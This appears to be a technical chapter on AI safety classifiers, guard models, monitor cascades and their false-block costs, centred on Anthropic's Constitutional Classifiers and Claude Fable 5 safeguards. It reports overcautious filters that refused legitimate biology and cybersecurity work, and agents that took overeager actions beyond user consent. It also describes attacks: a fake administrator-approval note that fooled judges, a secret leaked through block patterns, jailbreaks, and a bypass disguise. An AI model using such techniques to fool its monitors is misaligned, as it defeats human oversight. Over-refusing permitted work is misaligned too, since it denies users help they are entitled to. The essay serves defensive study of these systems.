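A refusal can hurt people directly, for example by stopping a warning from reaching Alice. It can also change what the agent does next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, treats a blocked action as having no external effect, so a block can never turn a safe history into an unsafe one. Ray notes that this assumption leaves out delays, retries, changes to the agent's memory and its awareness of being blocked.

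To see whether these matter, Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate, using two different learned judges. With the stricter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the more lenient judge, the figures were 29 and 22, too close to show a net benefit. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent changing course after a block, though only repeated runs without the gate could separate that from chance. The gate did not enlarge the allowed set in any of these cases, because the ungated system would also have permitted every successful action, but the ungated agent had not taken it.

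This makes it hard to predict a veto's effect from a static test. Ray proves that two systems can behave identically without a gate and have judges with identical error rates, yet need different amounts of blocking to stay safe. After the first block, one system stops, while the other proposes a new violation that the gate must also block.

Refusals can also leak information. In one of Dongol's cases, the monitor allows the agent to fetch a newsletter page and nothing else. An attacker plants text instructing the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret value is 0 and the attacker's own page otherwise. The monitor correctly blocks the attacker's page, but an attacker who can see whether a request went out learns whether the secret was 0.

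Another problem arises when the base policy depends on past events. The company might have a rule that once the agent marks a client's file as closed, it may not send that client any more mail. If the classifier mistakenly stops the agent from closing Alice's file, the base policy still permits mail to Alice. Each message is in the allowed set given what has actually happened, so the subset bound holds at every step. But without the classifier, the file would have been closed and the mail would have stopped. Designers can prevent this by exempting from the veto any action whose only effect is to withdraw permissions.

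### A bound on actions and a reduction in harm

The one-way rule limits the damage a bad component can do by permitting things, but any benefit from adding the component depends on how well it separates harmful actions from harmless ones. A classifier that blocks nothing satisfies the rule but provides no protection, and one that blocks everything also satisfies it.

*AgentTrust* (2026) reports results for a language-model judge added to fixed rules. The judge could only make a verdict stricter, and only when it was confident. On 630 actions that the developers had not used for tuning, the rules alone missed 6.1% of harmful actions. Adding the judge reduced this to 0.9%, and the false-positive rate stayed at 2.1%. If the judge never changed a verdict, the system would still be at least as strict as the rules alone, but the miss rate would return to 6.1%.

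An attacker can come close to causing that replacement. For each of 35 harmful requests, Ray added a 16-token note to the text that the judges read, claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. In a system with a sound base policy, such an attack could remove much of the judge's benefit without letting through any action that the base policy forbids.

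Attack rates alone are not enough to tell which kind of protection a system has. Yin compared two pairs of defences on 50 scenarios, 30 malicious and 20 harmless, with 12 variants of each attack. The first pair consisted of fixed checks. Risky tools needed a confirmation that the platform recorded and the model could not forge, and their inputs had to match approved values. The second pair was a keyword filter and a prompt telling the model to ignore planted instructions. No attack succeeded against either pair.

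With the fixed checks, the model still proposed the attacker's action in about half of the attacks, complete with every detail needed to run it, and the checks blocked it every time. With the prompt and filter, the model proposed a risky action in 23% of attacks but mostly left the details blank, so nothing could run. That result depended on the model continuing to behave this way. The prompt and filter also allowed none of the 20 harmless tasks to finish, while the fixed checks allowed all of them.

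The two defences began to differ, though only slightly, when Yin ran them on other tests. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time without defences, 1.9% with the prompt and filter, and 0.5% with the fixed checks. The difference between the two defences there narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. In 16 cases from another benchmark, JADE, one attack got past the prompt and filter and none got past the fixed checks. In AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks, the fixed checks did not significantly improve on having no defence, partly because legitimate recipients there were harder to list in advance. A structural guarantee therefore covers only what its rules describe, as the password changes had already shown.

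If a company measures no successful attacks on its email agent, it can find out why by repeating the test with a classifier that always approves. If an attack still fails, either the fixed rules blocked it or the main model did not attempt the forbidden action. To separate these two causes, testers can bypass the main model and submit the forbidden actions directly to the gate, with the classifier still approving everything. The one-way guarantee covers the actions that the gate still blocks.

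## Guard models and output filters, alone and combined

The classifier in the email example classifies a finished draft once. A guard model on a chatbot rarely gets a finished text, because the user sees the answer as the main model writes it. Holding the answer back until the guard had checked all of it would leave the user with a blank screen, so developers train guards to judge partial answers.

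### Stopping an answer partway

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes two guard models from Anthropic meant to keep Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checks the user's input, and the other checks Claude's output.

An input classifier scores the request first. If the score is too high, the system refuses and the main model writes nothing. Otherwise the main model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, an output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. As soon as that estimate reaches the threshold, the system stops the answer.

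If s_t is the score after token t and θ is the threshold, the answer stops at the first t for which

max(s_1, …, s_t) ≥ θ.

If θ is 0.6 and the scores run 0.02, 0.05, 0.31, 0.64, the answer stops at the fourth token, even if the fifth would have brought the score back down to 0.1. Every token is therefore another chance for a false block. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the guard, the system would cut off about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Real scores tend to move together from one token to the next, so the risk grows more slowly than this, but longer harmless answers are still more likely to be cut off.

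When a guard stops an answer partway, everything the user has already read would have appeared without the guard too. If a policy applies to each word as it comes out, the guard therefore only tightens it. But a policy about complete answers may require a warning that stopping early can cut off.

The system also has to act on the guard's decision. During the first public test, one participant seemed to have defeated the classifiers, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a deployment fault. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the fault could let the system release up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

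A guard can also be missing from part of the traffic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Both cases are failures of complete mediation, and a test of the classifier's accuracy would not reveal either one.

### Training a filter from written rules

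Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers from what they call a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In their chemistry example, the forbidden side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted side is there to limit false blocks, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might well learn to block chemistry in general.

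A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes requests for every category on both lists, along with answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the examples to add variety, and the developers mix in known styles of attack and a large pool of harmless conversations. They then train the classifiers on the labelled data. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the lists and generate new data, which is much quicker than collecting real examples of people trying to build weapons.

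The researchers invited 405 people to break a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten target questions. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

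The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A second version had smaller classifiers, a longer permitted list and new thresholds. Its developers tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within a fixed limit on false blocks. The second version blocked 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

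In these commonly quoted figures, the strongest evidence of robustness comes from a different system than the low refusal rate. People spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, while the second version, which enforced a different list of rules, faced only automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug-bounty programme on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

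Sharma and colleagues measured the two guards separately on a sample of prompts from the human test. With only its own safety training, the main model gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed. This share is the best measure of a filter's value in a stack, because a filter that stops most attacks overall may stop very few of the ones that reach it.

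### One classifier for both sides of the conversation

A guard that reads only the answer cannot detect when a harmless-looking answer is harmful as a reply to a particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate guards with an exchange classifier, which scores the request, then scores each new stretch of the answer in the context of the request.

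Researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk attacks. An attack was high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, which is roughly half the rate. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

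The researchers made up for that drawback with a cascade. A small classifier checks all traffic, and a larger one checks only what the small one flags. Because a flag triggers a second check instead of a refusal, the developers can set the small classifier to flag about 10% of traffic without refusing that much of it.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a_t stands for the activations at token t, the probe's score is

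s_t = σ(w · a_t + b),

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small guard model.

Training such a probe takes some care. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. The training labels apply to whole conversations, so an ordinary training method would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards one half. The researchers instead gave each token a weight that grows with the probe's own confidence of harm at that point:

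w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_k/τ).

Here z_t is the probe's raw total at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weighting favours the highest totals. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless barely count, so it can score the shared opening low without penalty, but a confident false alarm counts heavily. Because of the averaging, one odd token can no longer stop an answer by itself, which addresses part of the problem with long answers.

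| Design | Running cost of the guard, relative to the first design | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

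The cost saving is large. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running one of its large models.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran in the background on live traffic, and it includes any requests the system correctly flagged as harmful, so the system wrongly flagged at most one exchange in 2,000.

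The evidence on robustness is the weakest of the three. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over some 1,700 hours and found one high-risk attack. Because they found only one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes the figure for the oldest design. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the cascade without a probe, after much effort and with automated tools.

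### What later releases added

Anthropic has since put classifiers in front of much more capable models. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that were tuned conservatively and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When the safeguards triggered, users got an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than a refusal.

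The hundredfold difference between this 5% and the earlier 0.05% doesn't measure how much stricter the filters became, because the 5% counts sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If a session had 30 requests and the classifier triggered independently on 0.17% of requests, it would trigger in 5% of sessions. The newer filters also cover cybersecurity and most of biology, which make up far more of ordinary use than weapons do.

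Within three months, Anthropic both tightened and loosened its restrictions. The classifier it trained after the export-control order of June 2026 blocks the reported bypass "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic conceded that the new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

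In August, by contrast, the company loosened its biology safeguards relative to the June system. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model had launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless. Staff rewrote the constitution with outside experts, added detailed exemptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People decided on the loosening and made it by editing the rules, rather than the classifier relaxing its own threshold.

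For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, though it expected fewer false blocks than at Fable 5's launch. In November, the company kept the same split between public and vetted users, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Several filters that can each block

Most systems end up with more than one filter. The simplest way to combine them is to let any one of them block. If filter i wrongly blocks a share f_i of harmless cases and misses a share m_i of harmful ones, and the filters err independently, then

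false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2)…(1 − f_n)

false-negative rate = m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n.

If five filters err independently and each blocks 1% of harmless cases, together they block 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If each misses 20% of harmful cases, together they miss 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Stacking filters therefore looks worthwhile, because misses shrink by multiplication while false blocks grow almost by addition.

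A company that cannot accept a total false-block rate of 4.9% can raise every filter's threshold until the total falls to 1%. Each filter may then block only about 0.2% of harmless cases and will miss more attacks than before. A fair comparison between a stack and a single filter holds the total false-block rate fixed. Cunningham and colleagues do this in their analysis of probes and classifiers by setting every system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

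*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev et al., 2026) tests a stack of four checks, any one of which can block, and measures the effect of removing each one. The first check examines what a request would accomplish. The second looks for users who claim authority they may not have, and the third for conversations that drift towards a forbidden goal. The fourth reviews the finished answer. A single small language model performs all four, following a line of research in which a weaker but more trusted model reviews the work of a stronger one.

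On 50 attacks written by people, the full stack let 14% succeed, compared with 74% for the unguarded model. Removing the check on answers raised the figure to 32%. That check also caused the most false blocks. The full stack refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, and removing the answer check lowered this to 2%. On 16 probes built around false claims of authority, the stack blocked 12 with its check on claimed authority and none without it. Removing that check changed neither the 14% nor the 8%, so an engineer looking only at those figures might have deleted it as useless.

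So the checks in a stack can differ greatly in how much they contribute and how many false blocks they cause, and a formula that gives them all the same error rate doesn't account for this. The false-block figure is also incomplete because it doesn't cover the check for drifting conversations. That check does not run on a first message, and all 120 harmless prompts were single messages.

Guida and colleagues chose this rule over averaging the checks' scores because averaging can dilute a warning. If one check gives a score of 0.95 and three give 0.05, the average is 0.275, which is below a blocking threshold of 0.5. But Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by averaging a probe with a separate classifier, perhaps because both measured the same thing, so averaging could reduce their noise. Averaging weakens a check most when it looks for something the others ignore.

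### Filters that make the same mistakes

The product formula for misses holds only if the filters miss independently, which real filters rarely do. Guida and colleagues point out that one model runs all four of their checks, so a message that deceives it could disable all four at once, but they did not test for this.

Even if the filters' errors are not independent, five filters that each block 1% of harmless cases will, under the any-one-blocks rule, together block between 1%, if they all block the same cases, and 5%, if they never overlap. They can together miss as many as 20% of harmful cases, if they all miss the same ones, which is no better than using one filter.

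Even a small overlap in what filters miss can greatly increase their combined miss rate. Suppose five filters each miss 20% of harmful messages. If their misses were independent, only 0.03% of harmful messages would get past all five. But if 5% of harmful messages get past every filter and the remaining misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 5.0%. Testing the filters one at a time would not reveal this overlap, and adding more filters of the same kind would not bring the rate below 5%.

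When filters wrongly block the same harmless messages, they block fewer in total. If five filters each block 1% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, together they block about 4.9%. If 0.5% of harmless messages set off all five, the total falls to about 3.0%. However, a company's filters can miss the same attacks without sharing false alarms, because attackers look for messages that deceive every filter, while nobody is trying to make the filters block the same harmless messages.

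This is why it can help to combine filters that use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads the main model's activations and separate classifiers that read text. When they ranked attack attempts by score, the probe's ranking agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with a text classifier substantially reduced successful attacks. Pairing two text classifiers took more compute but improved only modestly on the better one. The invoice agent described earlier benefited in the same way from combining a language model with code.

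### Two votes out of three

Chemical plant engineers face a very similar choice. They worry that a safety system will fail to trip, or shut down the reactor, when pressure rises too high, and also that it will trip spuriously, which stops production and may make the restart risky. With one sensor, a single fault can cause either problem. If any one of three sensors can trip the plant, failures to trip become rare, but spurious trips roughly triple.

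Engineers therefore often require two out of three sensors to agree, written as 2oo3. A single sensor can then raise a false alarm without stopping the plant, or fail to respond without preventing a necessary shutdown.

If three filters err independently, each with probability p, two or more err on the same message with probability 3p² − 2p³. The table applies this formula to filters that each block 1% of harmless messages and miss 20% of harmful ones. The last two columns add the overlap described above, where 0.5% of harmless messages set off every filter and 5% of harmful ones get past every filter.

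| Rule for three filters | False blocks, independent | Misses, independent | False blocks, with overlap | Misses, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one blocks | 2.97% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| Two must agree | 0.03% | 10.4% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 48.8% | 0.5% | 43.3% |

If the filters' errors are independent, voting reduces false blocks from 1% with a single filter to 0.03%, and misses from 20% to 10.4%. Compared with the any-one-blocks rule, voting blocks fewer harmless messages but misses more harmful ones. In the earlier batch of 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful, any-one-blocks would stop about 28 harmless messages and miss less than one harmful one, while the vote would stop almost no harmless messages and miss about five harmful ones. Any-one-blocks is the better choice if a miss does more than about six times as much damage as a false block. A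 missed message about weapons easily meets that condition, but a slightly rude email may not.

Overlapping errors weaken each rule where it looked strongest. Misses under any-one-blocks rise almost sevenfold, and false blocks under the vote rise about seventeenfold. Plant engineers call this common-cause failure, as when one wrong calibration affects every sensor, and they reduce it by mixing sensors that work on different principles. But an attacker, unlike pressure in a reactor, searches for inputs that two filters will get wrong, and under the vote deceiving two of the three is enough.

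A vote among filters still satisfies the one-way rule if the fixed checks stay outside the vote. When any one filter can block a message, adding a filter always makes the system stricter, but under a vote it may not. If a company replaces its single classifier with a vote among that classifier and two new ones, any message that only the old classifier would have blocked now goes out.

### A second stage that can clear a flag

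The same difficulty is more serious for the cascades in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because their later stage exists largely to overrule the earlier one. In the production version, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 99% of what the probe escalated.

Claude Code's auto mode, which appeared in March 2026, shows the drawback of this. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project, which users can review later. A classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests. In its first stage, the classifier gives a single yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons before giving a final verdict.

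Both stages receive the user's messages and the actions the agent is attempting. The software removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action it should block, and it removes the files and web pages the agent has read, since those may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including them made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to finish the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user.

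Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

From these figures, we can calculate that the second stage clears about 95% of the flags on harmless actions, as intended, but also about 11% of the flags on overeager ones. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then over 10,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 800 false blocks and let through about one more overeager action. Many users would accept that trade, but not if the additional action did serious damage, such as deleting a production database.

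The 17% is also uncertain. It represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

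Is such a pipeline still one-directional? With A(B) as before, let A(S₁) and A(S₂) be the sets that the first and second stages would each leave unblocked. An action runs if the first stage passes it or the second stage clears it, so the system allows

A(B) ∩ (A(S₁) ∪ A(S₂)).

The pipeline allows a subset of A(B), so from the outside it can only veto. The rule fails between the stages. Since A(S₁) lies within A(S₁) ∪ A(S₂), adding the second stage can only enlarge what the first stage alone would allow. The second stage is a learned approver of whatever the first stage flagged.

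The formula also shows that a cascade is a vote in which both stages must agree to block, which engineers write as 2oo2. If each stage always gives the same verdict on the same action, running the more compute-intensive stage first would produce the same result but use more compute. The cascade misses at least as many harmful actions as its weaker stage, and an attacker has to deceive only one stage, rather than both as under any-one-blocks.

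The production version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* softens this by giving the first stage some weight in the final score, which is 0.55 times the probe's raw total plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose the system blocks when the final score is above zero, and the probe's total is 2. The classifier then has to return less than about −2.4 to clear the flag, and a higher probe total would require an even lower number. A slightly negative number is no longer enough, though an attacker who fully deceives the classifier might still get one that is low enough.

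Whether auto mode as a whole counts as restricting or permitting depends on what it is compared with, as with mail in Gmail. It is a restriction for users who had let Claude Code run every command unchecked, but a learned approver for those who had approved each command by hand.

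## False blocks and who pays for them

A component that can only veto requests leaves the system no worse off than it would be without the component when it misses a harmful request, but it causes a failure when it blocks a harmless one. A user whose innocent question is refused may complain, while a user who gets a harmful answer past the filter has good reason to keep quiet. Operators therefore usually learn about false blocks from users, but have to search for misses themselves.

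### Most blocks are false when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It then makes 95 correct blocks and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. In general,

share of blocks that are correct = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f),

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and f is its false-positive rate. The table changes one of these at a time.

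| Case | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Classifier catches every harmful request | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Harmful requests are ten times as common | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |

Catching the last five harmful requests would barely change the share of blocks that are correct, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

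The classifier may still be worth having. Making about 53 false blocks for each harmful request stopped is acceptable if the harmful requests concern nerve gas. But a company should consider that ratio when deciding how to treat the people it blocks. If every request came from a different account and the company suspended each account it blocked, it would suspend about 53 harmless users for every harmful one. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic removes users who consistently try to jailbreak its models, which is a narrower test than counting blocks. Counting blocks would be unfair because a virologist who asks about viruses all day may be falsely blocked more often than a careful attacker who asks once is blocked.

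### Chemists and everyone else

The 0.5% in this example is an average, and false blocks cluster around the subjects a classifier guards. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 filter against chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic. On 1,000 harmless chemistry queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations, the main model refused 3.6% by itself and the filter blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on ordinary traffic.

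The classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. They probably confuse advanced chemistry with weapons work more often because both involve detailed questions about reactions and reagents.

A rate like that can be hard to see in an average. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests are advanced chemistry questions and the classifier blocks 26% of them. Those 2,600 false blocks are more than half of the total, though they come from 1% of the traffic. The false-positive rate for everyone else is then about 0.24%. A chemist who sends 20 requests a day gets about five false blocks daily, while another user who sends as many gets about one every three weeks.

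Developers can reduce false blocks without giving up protection. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and held false blocks to a fixed limit, the larger ones caught more attacks. A developer can instead use a larger classifier to get fewer false blocks at the same robustness, though it costs more to run. The training examples also matter. Training on every attack an automated attacker found made the classifiers refuse too much, so the researchers discarded attacks that did not really get the harmful question answered. They also added a roughly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as "What is sarin gas?"

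The scope of the rules also affects how much traffic is refused. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the broader set of weapons rules from their human test, it refused about 1.74% of production traffic. Some of these rules were deliberately crude. Because attackers use codes to hide what they are asking, the classifiers had to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. They would also block someone teaching the model a language invented for a novel.

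### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

In 2025, Anthropic was still trying to block as little as possible. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that the company was trying to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses of biology rather than stop every one. The magazine also gave a commercial reason, that broader blocking would make Claude less helpful than its rivals.

Anthropic took a different approach when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It said in its launch announcement that it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a viral shell used to deliver gene therapies, a skill that could also help someone design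 a dangerous virus. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein software without explicit training for the task.

For the time being, most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. So did requests that classifiers flagged as cybersecurity work or as large-scale attempts to copy the model's abilities. Users saw a notice each time, and Anthropic conceded that the filters were stricter than ideal. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had known legitimate biology users would find this frustrating. It argued that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

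*Redeploying Fable 5* divides cybersecurity requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful ones. Anthropic designed its classifiers to block the last two groups and, as in biology, a safety margin of probably harmless requests. The cybersecurity margin was much larger than in any earlier release.

A margin reduces ordinary misses and makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.8, and an attacker finds a disguise that lowers the score to 0.5. The disguised request gets through at a threshold of 0.6, but is blocked at a threshold of 0.2. However, the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores at least 0.2 but below 0.6, which the higher threshold would let through.

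Anthropic believes the bypass behind the June export-control order used a disguise that unlocked only requests within this margin. The technique got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the margin worked as intended, since the attacker obtained nothing unique to Fable 5. But it also means the filter had been refusing defensive work that people could do with other models.

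### What independent testers found

Fable 5 was hard to evaluate because testers could not always be sure which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from several testing groups. When a prompt to Fable 5 was flagged, Opus 4.8 answered it in Anthropic's apps. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

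| What the testers measured | Refused or sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's report of fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, because that report covers all uses of the model, many of them unrelated to science or security. The testers' questions involve the guarded subjects far more often. They also measure blocks on harmless material almost by design, since public benchmarks are not written to help people make weapons.

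Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, scored Fable 5 in two ways. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the combined system scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer who looked only at the index would not have known how often Fable 5 would refuse a chemist's questions.

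How much a false block harms the user depends heavily on the fallback. A researcher whose question goes to a slightly weaker model may get a somewhat worse answer, while a developer whose program receives a refusal may have nothing to show the customer. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that switched to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of task that caused a switch.

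### Safeguards that users could not see

One group of Fable 5's safeguards would limit the model's help without the user knowing. When someone asked for help with building frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using lightly retrained weights. Anthropic described this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which reports its safety tests. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage in a blog post.

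Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Fable 5 would give weakened answers to at least 30% of their requests. Large organisations send more traffic than average, so the true share was probably lower.

The safeguard replaced the model's answer with a different one that the user might take for the model's best work, so it was not a veto under the definition given earlier. Because false blocks were also invisible to users, a harmless user who received a poor answer had no reason to report it, and Anthropic lost the complaints that normally reveal false blocks.

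Objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) records several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought it greatly strengthened the case that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, expected the limits to hold back people who build AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier and praised the model, found the safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

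Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make these safeguards visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company described a real difficulty in its explanation, which Willison also quotes. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it passes, so the developer needs time to make it robust. Attackers get no such signal from a hidden safeguard, so it can be narrower and cause very few false blocks. Anthropic concluded that secrecy had been "the wrong tradeoff". Its spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

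The critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction itself, and the reversal ended only the secrecy. Willison welcomed that change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Howard's complaint about unequal access to frontier research applies just as much to a visible restriction.

### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. With it, Fable 5 would help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and would give doctors more support with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

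Anthropic has described the 85% reduction it reported for this classifier in two ways. In August, it was the fall in biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, it was the fall in how often the safeguards fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first description would include research questions that Anthropic still wanted to block. Under either description, a student would probably notice the improvement, but a drug chemist might not notice any.

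The effect on total fallbacks depends on what share of them concerned biology. If half of all fallbacks concerned biology and nothing else changed, cutting those by 85% would reduce the total by about 43%.

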